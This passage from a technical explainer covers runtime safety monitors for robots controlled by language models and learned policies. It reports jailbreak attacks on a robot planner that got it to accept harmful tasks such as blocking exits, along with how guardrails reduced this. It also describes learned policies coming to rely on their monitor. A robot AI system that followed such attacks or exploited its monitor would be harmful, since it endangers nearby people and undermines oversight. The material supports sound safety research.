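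A separate test on 100 scripted scenarios, 70 of them unsafe, is more informative. Monitors from the finished translator caught 41 of the unsafe scenarios, while monitors built from correct, human-made labels caught 54. The remaining 16 needed kinds of check that nobody had programmed, such as tracking the heat from a reaction, so translation errors account for the other 13 of the translator's 29 misses. The scoring also credited 7 catches to a robot with no safety layer, so the monitors themselves probably contributed somewhat fewer than 41.

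When the rules came from unfamiliar sources, the translated conditions resembled the correct ones much less, but the share of unsafe scenarios caught barely changed (58.2%, compared with 58.6% for familiar sources). Yang and colleagues explain that the prewritten checks supply most of the logic once the translator has identified the right actions and chemicals. Much of the protection therefore comes from the checks and the registry that engineers wrote.

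The monitors also ran alongside a learned policy in a simulated laboratory, where they changed fewer than 0.5% of its commands. The policy's success rate rose from 50.0% to 56.7% for pouring and from 33.3% to 46.7% for one heating task, but results varied by 10 to 15 percentage points between repetitions. In a harder pouring test, the full system raised the success rate from 10% to 40%. Most of that gain came from a filter on joint positions and speeds, which uses no written rules. A physical laboratory would add sensing errors. For example, the monitor's record of a beaker's contents would be wrong if someone topped it up by hand.

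### Rules that depend on the scene

Engineers can translate the rule about hypochlorite once and reuse it, but they can't do this with "do not harm anyone" because what the robot must avoid depends on who and what is nearby. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which therefore uses a language model to write new constraints while the robot works. RoboGuard gives the model a short list of general safety rules, a description of the robot and a map of the objects and places around it. If a person appears on the map, the model can add a temporal logic formula that forbids driving to that spot.

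A second language model plans the robot's task. Conventional software translates the plan into the same logic and checks it against the safety formulas. If the plan violates them, the robot follows the formulas instead. The model that writes the constraints never receives the user's instructions, so those instructions cannot make it drop a rule.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard against deliberate attacks. They chose seven harmful behaviours, such as blocking an emergency exit or knocking a shelf onto a bystander, and worded each in ten ways. With three simulated environments, this gave 210 tests for each attack method. Under the strongest attack on the unguarded planner, the robot accepted 92.3% of the harmful tasks. RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3%, or 5.2% when the attacker could also see its internal state. On a real wheeled robot, the same kind of attack succeeded with all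 35 harmful prompts without RoboGuard and with none when it was on. RoboGuard blocked none of the safe tasks.

The remaining failures came from missing or unsuitable constraints. In some tests, for example, the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. When Ravichandran and colleagues had the model write formulas without first reasoning step by step, the share of successful attacks in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

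### Guards, invariants and abort conditions

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, a system that acts one step earlier, deciding whether the robot should accept a command at all. A language model lists possible hazards, first from the command alone, then with the scene added, and finally with what it has been told about the user. Another stage tries to match each hazard to a template from a human-written library. Fixed rules then authorise, reject or defer the command. The system defers if important information is missing or a hazard has no template.

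For an authorised command, the templates supply a task safety contract with three kinds of condition, illustrated here with the warehouse robot and the bleach.

| Condition | When the monitor checks it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Guard | Before a particular action | Before the robot places the bleach, the shelf must contain no acid |
| Invariant | After every action | The bottle is closed and upright |
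| Abort condition | Before and after every action | Liquid is leaking from the bottle |

Before the robot moves, a program steps through the plan and works out where each object would be after each action. A plan that puts the bleach next to the descaler violates the guard, and the planner gets a limited number of attempts to correct the plan. During execution, the monitor checks the conditions again using the current scene. Any violation stops the robot, and the planner cannot override the stop.

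An invariant should hold all the time, but this monitor tests it only between actions. If driving down an aisle counts as one action and takes 13 seconds, a bottle that tips over after two seconds goes unnoticed for another 11. Engineers could split the drive into shorter actions or use a separate monitor that checks continuously.

Obi and colleagues tested the gate on 230 written commands, including 100 unsafe and 83 safe ones. They compared it with two language models that judged the commands directly, with RoboGuard, and with SELP, a planner that derives constraints from the command.

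| System | Unsafe commands accepted (of 100) | Safe commands accepted (of 83) |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0 | 77 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 10 |
| SELP | 26 | 71 |
| RoboGuard | 39 | 62 |

RoboGuard's 39% is much higher than the 2.3% in its own evaluation, but the two tests used different commands. Ravichandran and colleagues tried to make the robot do things that its rules plainly forbid. Many of the hazards in Obi and colleagues' test come from missing information, as when someone asks the robot to bring a bottle whose contents are unknown. RoboGuard cannot ask what is in the bottle. In a further test with 30 hazardous simulated scenarios, RoboGuard allowed 28 and SafeGate allowed none.

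These results probably overstate SafeGate's performance, because its developers also built the benchmark and chose scenarios that test the kinds of reasoning it was designed for. Even if the commands were a random sample, accepting zero of 100 is compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to about 3%. SafeGate also asked for clarification on only 28.3% of the ambiguous commands, compared with 91.3% for GPT-4o. SafeGate, SELP and RoboGuard all ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the figures may differ with current models.

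The benchmark covers only the gate. Obi and colleagues also tried the contracts on a real robot and found them useful, but give no figures for how often the contracts prevented a hazard or stopped the robot needlessly.

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) provides some separate evidence that checking during execution matters. In 1,000 simulated trials, systems that checked a task only before it started detected none of the violations that arose later, which follows from their design. A system that kept monitoring detected 61.3% of them, so it still missed more than a third.

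### What is guaranteed when a language model wrote the constraint

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that RoboGuard always produces a plan that satisfies its safety formulas, whatever the planner proposed. They point out that the robot's safety depends on whether the formulas match what the designer meant by "safe". The proof also assumes the map is correct and complete, so a plan to put bleach beside a descaler that is missing from the map would pass.

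SafeGate has a similar dependence. Its decision rules are fixed and deterministic, but a language model supplies the list of hazards. If the model omits "toxic gas", no rule will reject the command on that ground, and the contract will contain no guard against it.

Zheng and colleagues recommend treating language models as assistants whose specifications need independent checks. These checks cover syntax, type consistency, whether the conditions can all be true at once, and whether each one traces back to a requirement and fits the system's observed behaviour. Suppose the acid is on shelf 4, but the model writes a formula that forbids placing bleach on shelf 5. The syntax and types are correct, and the robot can obey the formula. Someone comparing the formula with the original requirement and the stock list would find the error, but recorded runs would reveal it only if they included bleach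 on one of those shelves.

Reviewing every constraint is feasible and probably necessary for a fixed set of laboratory rules. If a translator gets each rule right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, a set of 40 rules has only a 13% chance of being free of errors. But RoboGuard generates constraints while the robot is working, so nobody can review each one in advance. Engineers can only test how often the model generates correct constraints in a sample of scenes, which gives them a statistical estimate instead of a proof.

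### Learning to recognise a failing run

Even a perfect translator cannot help with failures that nobody wrote a rule for. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) show in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* how varied these failures can be. One learned policy had the simple task of putting a square part on a peg. It sometimes failed to pick the part up, dropped it early or late, or left it tilted on the peg in one of several ways.

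FAIL-Detect needs only successful runs for training. A network learns to convert the camera images and robot positions from those runs into values that look like ordinary random noise. Unfamiliar observations tend to produce unusually large values, so the method uses the size of the values as its failure score. Xu and colleagues report that it detected failures sooner and more accurately than earlier methods.

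Like the out-of-distribution monitors for perception, FAIL-Detect can raise false alarms when conditions are unfamiliar but the robot can still succeed. In one test, the robot had to fold a crumpled towel with a blue spatula beside it. Its training data included neither crumpled towels nor the spatula. The robot usually failed but sometimes succeeded.

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) checks the policy's actions instead. Many policies plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again. Suppose the robot plans movements 1 to 8, carries out 1 to 4 and then plans 5 to 12. Both plans include movements 5 to 8. If the two versions differ greatly, the robot may be behaving erratically. A good policy may have several acceptable ways to do the same thing, so the monitor, called Sentinel, samples many possible plans each time and compares their distributions.

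A robot can also fail smoothly, for example by repeatedly reaching for a bottle without grasping it. Sentinel therefore has a second check, in which a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) answers questions about a video of the robot's progress. According to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a dissertation with a chapter on Sentinel, the monitor needs only a set of successful runs and a description of the task. The original paper cautions that the two categories may not cover every failure and that the method does not formally guarantee detection.

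*SAFE* (2025) presents a monitor for vision-language-action models, which may be given tasks the monitor wasn't trained on. The monitor reads the model's internal features, the numbers the network calculates just before it produces a movement. In some simulated tests, these features moved into the same region whenever a run was failing, even across different tasks. A small second network learns to turn the features into a failure score. It needs both successful and failed runs for training, but people only have to label whether each run succeeded, not when it went wrong. Calculating the score takes less than a millisecond.

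### Choosing the alarm threshold

A failure score becomes a monitor only when engineers choose the value that triggers an alarm. FAIL-Detect and SAFE both set this value by conformal calibration on the scores of successful runs not used for training.

Suppose the warehouse robot has completed 99 such runs. Engineers take the highest score from each and sort them from smallest to largest. For a false-alarm target of 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. The general formula for its position k is

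k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where n is the number of runs, α is the target and the brackets mean rounding up. Here, k = 100 × 0.95 = 95.

This works because, if a new successful run comes from the same conditions as the old ones, its highest score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The score exceeds the threshold only if it falls in the top five, so the probability of a false alarm is 5%. With fewer than 19 recorded runs, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, so no recorded score can serve as the threshold.

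The two methods extend this idea by using a threshold that changes during the run. SAFE's simpler version adds a value between 0 and 1 to its score at every step, so the score keeps rising even in a successful run. A fixed threshold would be too low for the end of a long task or too high for the beginning.

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that engineers might have recorded. For any one set, the true rate will usually be between about 2% and 9%. The rate is per run, so if the robot successfully shelves 200 bottles a day, staff should expect about ten false alarms a day.

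The calibration does not show how many failures the monitor misses. A monitor that gave every run a random score would also meet the 5% target, but it would miss 95% of the failures. As with the lidar monitor, false alarms can outnumber real ones when most runs are harmless, so the target does not mean that 95% of alarms are real.

### How well the learned monitors work

*SAFE* reports tests of a monitor on several vision-language-action models, in simulation and on a real robot arm. The arm performed 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or putting a marker in a cup, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each. In each round of testing, the monitor had not been trained on three of the tasks.

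The main measure is the probability that a failed run gets a higher score than a successful one. Guessing would give 50%. On unfamiliar tasks in simulation, SAFE averaged 78%, compared with 74% for the best earlier approach. On unfamiliar tasks with the real arm, no method exceeded 64%. The researchers suspect that the real tasks were more varied and that their failures had less in common.

Such tests can easily give misleading results. In one simulator, successful runs end early and failed ones continue until time runs out, so a monitor that only counted seconds would score 100%. The researchers avoided this by comparing all runs of a task after the same length of time.

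SAFE's false-alarm rate was close to the target in two of five sets of tests and above it in the other three. The calibration runs came from familiar tasks and the test runs from unfamiliar ones, so the symmetry behind the calibration no longer held. *SAFECAST* (2026) finds that changes in the images or the wording of instructions can also make such monitors warn late or miss failures. It addresses this by training and calibrating the monitors on altered versions of the same tasks. Changing images and wording together helped more than changing only one. A monitor trained in simulation and calibrated on real runs did better than one with more expensive training on a real robot.

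Sentinel's check for erratic movements performed unevenly in the SAFE tests. On unfamiliar tasks, it scored 85% with one model, whose failures often involved unstable movements, but only 48% with another. The tests sampled 10 plans each time instead of the original 256, which may have weakened the check. Even 10 samples made the two models 1.5 and 2.2 times slower.

It is harder to say how much warning these monitors give. The SAFE researchers marked when each failure occurred in recorded videos, and the monitor could often detect failures early in a run, possibly before the marked time. But they note that the time of failure can be ambiguous, for example when a robot freezes and might still recover. In some of their examples, the alarm came after the object had slipped from the gripper or the robot had missed its grasp. An alarm that late cannot prevent a dropped bottle of bleach from spilling,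 though it can keep the robot from driving through the spill.

To give earlier warnings, *ReAP* (2026) aims to predict the risk of an action instead of recognising a failure that is already visible. *FailBench* (2026) addresses the reliability of warnings by examining how far vision-language models can be trusted to judge whether a robot has succeeded.

### Choosing between rules and learned scores

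A learned score can catch failures that nobody described, such as a bottle slipping because its label is wet. But it still depends on someone's definition of failure. If the people labelling the runs count any bottle that ends up on a shelf as a success, the monitor will learn to treat putting bleach beside acid as normal. Sentinel's check for erratic movements would probably miss this error too, because the robot can move steadily while making it. If someone has written a rule against storing incompatible chemicals together, that rule will catch the error whenever the robot identifies both bottles correctly.

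Rules are also easier to explain. An alarm from a rule can identify the shelf, the two chemicals and the condition that the robot broke, and an engineer can check whether each is correct. An alarm from a learned monitor reports a score of, say, 0.83 against a threshold of 0.79, so someone has to watch the video to find out what happened, and may not find anything. Because a rule identifies the problem, it can block one action and let the robot try another shelf, whereas a bare score provides little basis for any response more specific than stopping, backing up or asking for help.

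Engineers can prove that a plan satisfies a rule's formula, but not that the formula covers every hazard. For a learned score, they can prove a limit on false alarms under stable conditions, but they can only estimate the rate of missed failures, which requires many failed runs. If a monitor catches all of 30 recorded failures, its true miss rate could still be almost 10%. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1%, engineers would need about 300 failed runs without a miss, all from the conditions in which the robot will work.

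For the warehouse robot, it makes sense to write rules for the few severe hazards that engineers can name, such as incompatible chemicals, and to use a learned score for the many ways of dropping or misplacing a bottle. Engineers should not rely on the learned score to catch hazards the rules miss. SAFE, for instance, computes its score from the internal features of the policy it monitors, so if the policy mistakes bleach for water, the score may be based on the same mistake.

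## What independence between monitor and component means

A monitor can be independent of a component in at least four senses, and it can meet three of them and still fail at the same moments as the component. Most engineers would call the warehouse robot's lidar monitor independent because, unlike SAFE, it has its own sensor and uses no data from the learned components.

### Four meanings of the word

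| Meaning | Example in the warehouse | How both can still fail together |
|---|---|---|
| The component cannot disturb the monitor | The monitor runs on its own computer, so a crash in the detector's software does not stop it | Both computers work normally, and both miss a person |
| They use different information | The detector uses a camera and the monitor uses a lidar | Fog drifting out of the cold store hides people from the camera and scatters the laser pulses |
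| They have different developers and methods | One team trained the detector, and another wrote the monitor's code by hand | Both teams worked from a hazard list that leaves out forklifts with raised forks |
| Their failures are statistically independent | The monitor misses the same share of hazards whether or not the detector has failed | They sometimes do, but only as often as chance predicts |

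Engineers can check separation, information sources and development methods by examining the robot and the project's records. Statistical independence is a claim about how often failures coincide over many situations. It holds if

P(both fail) = P(component fails) × P(monitor fails)

This means that learning that the component has failed does not change the probability that the monitor has failed too.

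The other kinds of independence are still useful, because each removes some causes of joint failure. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London because their feed tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) explains that the computer in charge was sending correct commands to the fuel pumps, but a fault blocked them. A separate device measured the fuel levels and could raise an alarm, but the aircraft's warning system disregarded that alarm unless both fuel computers had failed, and it did not detect that they had. The monitor had its own measurements, but its alarm depended on the health of the system it was monitoring.

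Better separation would have given the crew an earlier warning. It would not help with a cause outside the machine, such as fog.

### Why multiplying failure rates goes wrong

Suppose the warehouse robots have 100,000 encounters with people, of which 1,000 take place in fog near the cold store. The detector and the monitor each fail in half of the foggy encounters and in no others, so each fails in 500 encounters, or 0.5% of the total. An analyst who assumes statistical independence would multiply these rates and expect both to fail in 0.0025% of encounters, or 2.5 of them.

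But even if the two fail independently within the fog, both fail in a quarter of the 1,000 foggy encounters. That is 250 encounters, or 0.25% of the total, which is 100 times the analyst's figure. The monitor works in 99.5% of all encounters, but its coverage of the detector's failures is only 50%, because the detector fails only in fog, where the monitor fails half the time.

The two averages do not determine how often the detector and monitor fail together. They fail together 500 times if they fail in exactly the same foggy encounters, and never if each fails in the half that the other handles.

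Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, developed a general model of this effect. It treats each program as a random draw from all the programs that developers might write for a task. Every situation x has a difficulty θ(x), the probability that a randomly drawn program fails in it. For two separately drawn programs,

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

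where E is the average over all situations and Var is the variance, a measure of how much the difficulty differs between them. In the fog example, θ is 0.5 in 1% of situations and zero in the rest. The squared average is 0.0025% and the variance is 0.2475%, which add up to 0.25%. A variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all situations are equally difficult. In this model, then, separate development leads to statistically independent failures only in a world without hard cases.

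A camera detector and a lidar monitor don't find the same situations equally hard. For such pairs, Littlewood and Rushby use a later version of the model by Littlewood and Miller:

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here p_A and p_B are the average failure probabilities. The covariance, Cov, is positive if situations that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. Dim light, for example, affects a camera but not a lidar, which supplies its own light. If every situation that was hard for the camera were easy for the lidar, and vice versa, joint failures would be rarer than independence predicts. This possibility is the best argument for giving a monitor its own sensor. However, engineers usually do not know the covariance for their own system and have no easy way to estimate it.

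### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

The best-known test of whether separately developed programs fail independently used conventional software. Some engineers had hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment in which 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students could not discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests.

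The programs then ran on a million random test cases, with a 28th, thoroughly tested version supplying the correct answers. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Given their individual failure rates, that would have happened on about 126 tests if they had failed independently. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

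Some pairs were far worse than this average. One program failed on 323 tests, and a particular program from the other university failed on all of them too. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one. Using the second program to check the first would not have helped.

Many of the shared mistakes concerned difficult parts of the problem. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program could calculate the angle they form, which must be 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the second case. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds numbers. Knight and Leveson attribute these faults to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical methods, not to the specification.

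The experiment covered one small problem, and the longest program had about 1,000 lines. Most of the programmers had little professional experience, although the one with the most experience in real-time software made some of the same mistakes as others. Knight and Leveson conclude that calculations based on independence can overstate the reliability of multiple versions, not that multiple versions are useless. Some proponents of the method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

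A lidar monitor differs much more from a neural network than these programs did from one another, so its failures may overlap less, but this is hard to show. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at the very high reliability that life-critical systems need. Suppose the detector and the monitor each fail in one encounter in 10,000, and a safety case depends on their failing together in only one in 100 million. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300 million encounters without a joint failure. A single robot with one encounter a minute would need 570 years. A fleet of 1,000 robots could do it in seven months, but only if nobody changed the software or the warehouse in that time.

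Bloomfield and Rushby see no strong reason to believe in independence for learned perception either, because some scenes are hard for any system to interpret. In one San Francisco accident, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and knocked them under the wheels of a Cruise self-driving car, which dragged them several yards. Probably no training set contained such an event, and developers seem to keep finding new rare cases as they collect more data. Diverse perception systems are generally more reliable than single ones, but nobody can say by how much in a particular case.

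### The argument for a "possibly perfect" monitor

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to justify multiplying probabilities without assuming that failures are independent. The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system contains about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

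Their argument replaces the question of how often the simple channel fails with the question of whether it can fail at all. They call a channel perfect if it will never violate its critical safety properties, however long it operates. Assessors can't be certain of this, but they can estimate the probability that the channel is imperfect. With A as the complex channel and B as the simple one, the argument runs as follows:

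1. Either channel can make the system safe, so the system fails only if both fail.
2. A perfect B never fails. The system can therefore fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
3. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
4. Learning that B is imperfect does not change the probability that A fails in the present situation, because imperfection is a fixed property of B's design and is the same in every situation.
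5. The probability of system failure is therefore at most p_A × p_B, where p_A is the probability that A fails in a given situation and p_B is the probability that B is imperfect.

Step 4 removes the problem of hard cases. In the fog example, if the monitor failed, the robot was probably in fog, where the detector was likely to fail too. But knowing that the monitor's design is imperfect doesn't help us judge whether the robot is in fog.

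Suppose the warehouse robot's learned components cause a hazard in 0.5% of encounters, and assessors see a 1% chance that the monitor is imperfect. The chance that an encounter ends in harm is then at most 0.005%. This bound averages over a 99% chance that the monitor averts every hazard and a 1% chance that up to 0.5% of encounters end in harm. All the robots run the same monitor, so an imperfection would affect the whole fleet.

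In practice, assessors do not know p_A and p_B exactly, and their doubts about the two can be linked. If channel A fails a test because its developers misunderstood a requirement, assessors may start to wonder about channel B. Littlewood and Rushby put such shared doubts into a separate term C, the probability of a flaw common to both channels:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

P_A and P_B are now the assessors' estimates, assuming there is no common flaw. With values they consider plausible, 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for P_A and 10⁻² for P_B, the result is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 50,000 demands. Half of this comes from C. Reducing the probability that channel B is imperfect by a factor of ten would only lower the total to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, so beyond a certain point, looking for common flaws is more useful than improving the monitor.

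Littlewood and Povyakalo later found a method that does not need C to account for linked doubts. If assessors are 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴, they can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. The system bound is the product of the two individual bounds, and the remaining 15% doubt is the sum of the 5% and 10% doubts. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect" in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

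### Perfect at the wrong task

Perfection in this argument refers to specific safety properties, so the argument fails if those properties are wrong. A mathematical proof that the monitor's code is correct shows only that the code meets its specification, so it does not rule out errors in the properties themselves.

Littlewood and Rushby illustrate the danger with American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that went into a series of stalls in May 1997. A monitor checked whether the data from an electronic connection was physically plausible, and it treated a roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign that the connection had failed. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset, as specified, and the pilots' main instruments went blank while they were trying to recover.

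The lidar monitor on the warehouse robot has a similar weakness. Even if engineers implement its stopping-distance rule flawlessly, the robot will still drive into forklift forks raised above the plane that the lidar scans. Because how well the rule matches the real hazard varies between situations, Littlewood and Rushby treat this match as a matter of reliability rather than perfection. That reliability needs its own estimate, in which hard cases again matter.

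The argument also does not work for most learned monitors, because a single failure in the final tests disproves perfection and developers usually report many. The York monitor for speed signs, for example, chose the wrong risk band for 8% of its test images. For such monitors, engineers have to estimate coverage, which depends on the component being monitored.

### When a safer component makes the whole robot less safe

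A common way to estimate accidents is

accident rate = hazard rate × (1 − coverage)

Engineers can measure the two factors separately, which takes much less testing than waiting for accidents. Suppose the warehouse robots' policy causes 100 hazards per million kilometres and the monitor has a coverage of 99%. The robots then have one accident per million kilometres. Developers retrain the policy, and the number of hazards falls to 40. If they keep using the old coverage figure, they will predict 0.4 accidents. But if coverage has fallen to 95%, the robots will have two accidents per million kilometres, twice as many as before and five times the prediction.

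This can happen even if nobody has changed the monitor, which could avert 99 of the 100 hazards before the update and can avert 38 of the 40 afterwards. The policy has learned to avoid most of the hazards that the monitor would have caught anyway. It may also have learned to turn more tightly around the ends of shelves, which saves time but creates one more hazard that the lidar detects too late.

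Lower coverage means the robots are less safe only if the policy causes more of the hazards that get past the monitor. If retraining had only removed hazards that the monitor could handle, coverage would have fallen to 39 out of 40, or 97.5%, but there would still have been one accident.

### A simulation with five versions of a driver

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022), Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli looked for this effect in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They trained a neural network to drive the car by trial and error and saved it at five stages of one training run, C1 to C5. The monitor was conventional software that used a lidar, which the network did not use. It estimated the distance and relative speed of objects ahead from two successive lidar scans and braked if a collision was imminent. The monitor was therefore independent of the network in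 the sense that it used different information, and it was hand-written rather than learned.

Each version of the network drove 2,400 scenarios. These combined 150 routes with four levels of traffic and four random variations. The default level had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the others had twice as many pedestrians, twice as many vehicles or both.

The network first drove without the monitor until the car crashed or reached its destination. Terrosi and colleagues then replayed the same run with the monitor on, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. They counted earlier alerts as false alarms. Without this restriction, an early false alarm might have slowed the car and prevented the dangerous situation, so the replay would not have tested the monitor on the same hazard. Coverage was the share of crashes that the monitor prevented.

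The network by itself became much safer overall. On the default level, crashes per kilometre fell from 0.95 for C1 to 0.50 for C2, rose to 0.66 for C3 and ended at 0.29 for C5. Coverage fell from 76% for C1 and C2 to 57% for C5. The table compares C2 with C5, the two safest versions.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, C2 → C5 | Coverage, C2 → C5 | Crashes per km with monitor, C2 → C5 |
|---|---|---|---|
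| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| More pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| More vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| More of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

At all four levels, C5 crashed less often than C2 without the monitor but more often with it. With more vehicles, C5 caused 26% fewer crashes than C2 when unmonitored and 18% more when monitored. Averaged over the four levels, the monitored car crashed 0.174 times per kilometre with C5. Combining C5's unmonitored crash rate with the monitor coverage measured for C2 would have predicted 0.107, which is 39% too low.

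The monitor still prevented many crashes with every version, and the monitored car was safer with C5 than with C1. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers need to test the component and monitor together after every change to the component, which is much more work than assessing each separately.

The results show that the effect can occur, but not how common it is. All five versions came from a single training run, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. The 4% increase on the default level could be due to chance, although all four levels showed an increase. The paper also doesn't report which kinds of crash became more common, so it offers little guidance on how to prevent the effect.

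The simulated car was also extremely dangerous, since even the best version would have crashed about once every three and a half kilometres without the monitor. A mature system might change less with each update. But good monitors are more sensitive to a loss of coverage. The share of hazards that end in a crash rises by a factor of 1.8 when coverage falls from 76% to 57%, and by a factor of five when it falls from 99% to 95%.

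The replay method also meant that the monitor could prevent crashes but never cause them. It raised false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of time steps, which at ten steps per second averages one every 10 to 25 seconds. In real traffic, such a car might brake so often that other vehicles would run into it. A network that learned bolder manoeuvres could also provoke more needless stops.

### Policies that learn to rely on their monitor

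Terrosi and colleagues trained their network without the monitor and wondered whether using its alerts in training would make the loss of coverage worse. Training with a monitor can create a different problem. If a warehouse policy learns by trial and error and the monitor always brakes in time, driving straight at a pallet never leads to a collision, so the policy gets no signal that it should have braked itself. If it is also rewarded for driving fast, it may learn to rely on the monitor to brake.

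In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents in simulation to test whether they would come to depend on a monitor. The agents had to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The experiments covered two learning algorithms, four types of monitor and several ways of using the monitor in training, each with ten random starting points. After training, every agent attempted its task 100 times with the monitor and 100 times without it. A large drop in performance without the monitor meant that the agent had come to depend on it.

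The table shows average success rates for one algorithm and one type of monitor. The monitor simulated ahead to check whether a backup controller could still keep the system safe.

| Task | Penalty when the monitor intervened in training | Success with monitor | Success without monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
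| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Dependence was clearest for docking in two dimensions, where a penalty reduced but did not eliminate it. In three dimensions, agents trained with the penalty did just as well without the monitor. These results are averages, and some agents became dependent while others with the same training did not. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents "sometimes" come to depend on a monitor and that chance plays a large part.

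Agents were least likely to become dependent on monitors that compared the system's state with a recoverable set calculated in advance and switched to a backup controller only at the last moment. Such monitors leave the agent more room to explore and learn from its own actions. Agents that trained without a monitor but lost points for unsafe behaviour were consistently among the best. Training this way is an option in simulation, but not for a robot that learns in an aisle where people walk.

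*Learning When to Act* (2026) reports that controllers for three simulated machines performed worse with their safety monitor disabled. But disabling the monitor also removed the penalty for interventions, so the result does not show whether a finished controller depended on the monitor or had only benefited from it in training.

The tasks in the study by Hamilton and colleagues were all much simpler than driving through a warehouse. The agents knew the full state of the system and did not have to interpret camera images, and the monitors had equations for how the system moved. A real monitor sometimes intervenes too late or without need, which might teach a policy not to rely on the monitor, or to exploit patterns in how it intervenes. Hamilton and colleagues did not test either possibility.

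If dependence occurred in the warehouse, ordinary tests could easily miss it, because the robot would work well as long as the monitor was on. Suppose a dependent policy causes 1,000 hazards per million kilometres instead of 40, so that with 95% coverage there would be 50 accidents instead of two. Simulated runs with the monitor switched off would reveal the difference before the robot drove near anyone.

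## Design rules for keeping the monitor independent

The warehouse robot's monitor could lose its independence through changes that each look sensible. One engineer might let it read the detector's output to reduce false alarms, and another might move it onto the detector's computer to save a circuit board. Design rules can prevent this, but every rule has drawbacks and some rules conflict.

### Facts from the component

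A monitor should not rely only on information or confidence scores from the component it checks, because it would repeat the component's errors. Engineers would break this rule if they switched off the lidar check whenever the detector was 99% confident that an aisle was empty. The robot would no longer stop for hanging plastic wrap, but the check would also no longer protect a worker whom the detector confidently missed.

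The monitor can still use the detector's output to make its limit stricter. If the detector reports a person, the monitor can apply the longer stopping distance for someone walking. If the detector reports nobody, the monitor keeps its usual limit, so the robot still stops unnecessarily for the plastic wrap.

*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) examines a proposal from the car industry that breaks the rule less obviously. A learned component estimates a quantity, such as tyre grip, and the uncertainty of that estimate. If the uncertainty is too high, other software replaces the estimate with a worst-case value. Fenn and colleagues object that a component can be wrong and still give a low uncertainty. If such a component on the warehouse robot rated a wet floor as dry with low uncertainty, the monitor might allow one metre for a stop that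 takes two.

The American standard ASTM F3269 covers aircraft with functions that are too complex to certify in the usual way. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues describe how the standard's draft second edition lets the monitor use assured data directly but requires an input manager to check unassured data for consistency first. Such checks catch absurd values more easily than wrong but plausible ones.

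Suppose the motion software reports a speed of 1 metre per second when the robot is travelling at 2. With braking at 2 metres per second squared, a monitor using the reported speed would allow 25 centimetres for a stop that needs a metre. The monitor can detect the error with its own lidar. If the distance to a wall straight ahead shrinks by 20 centimetres between scans taken 0.1 seconds apart, the robot's speed is 2 metres per second.

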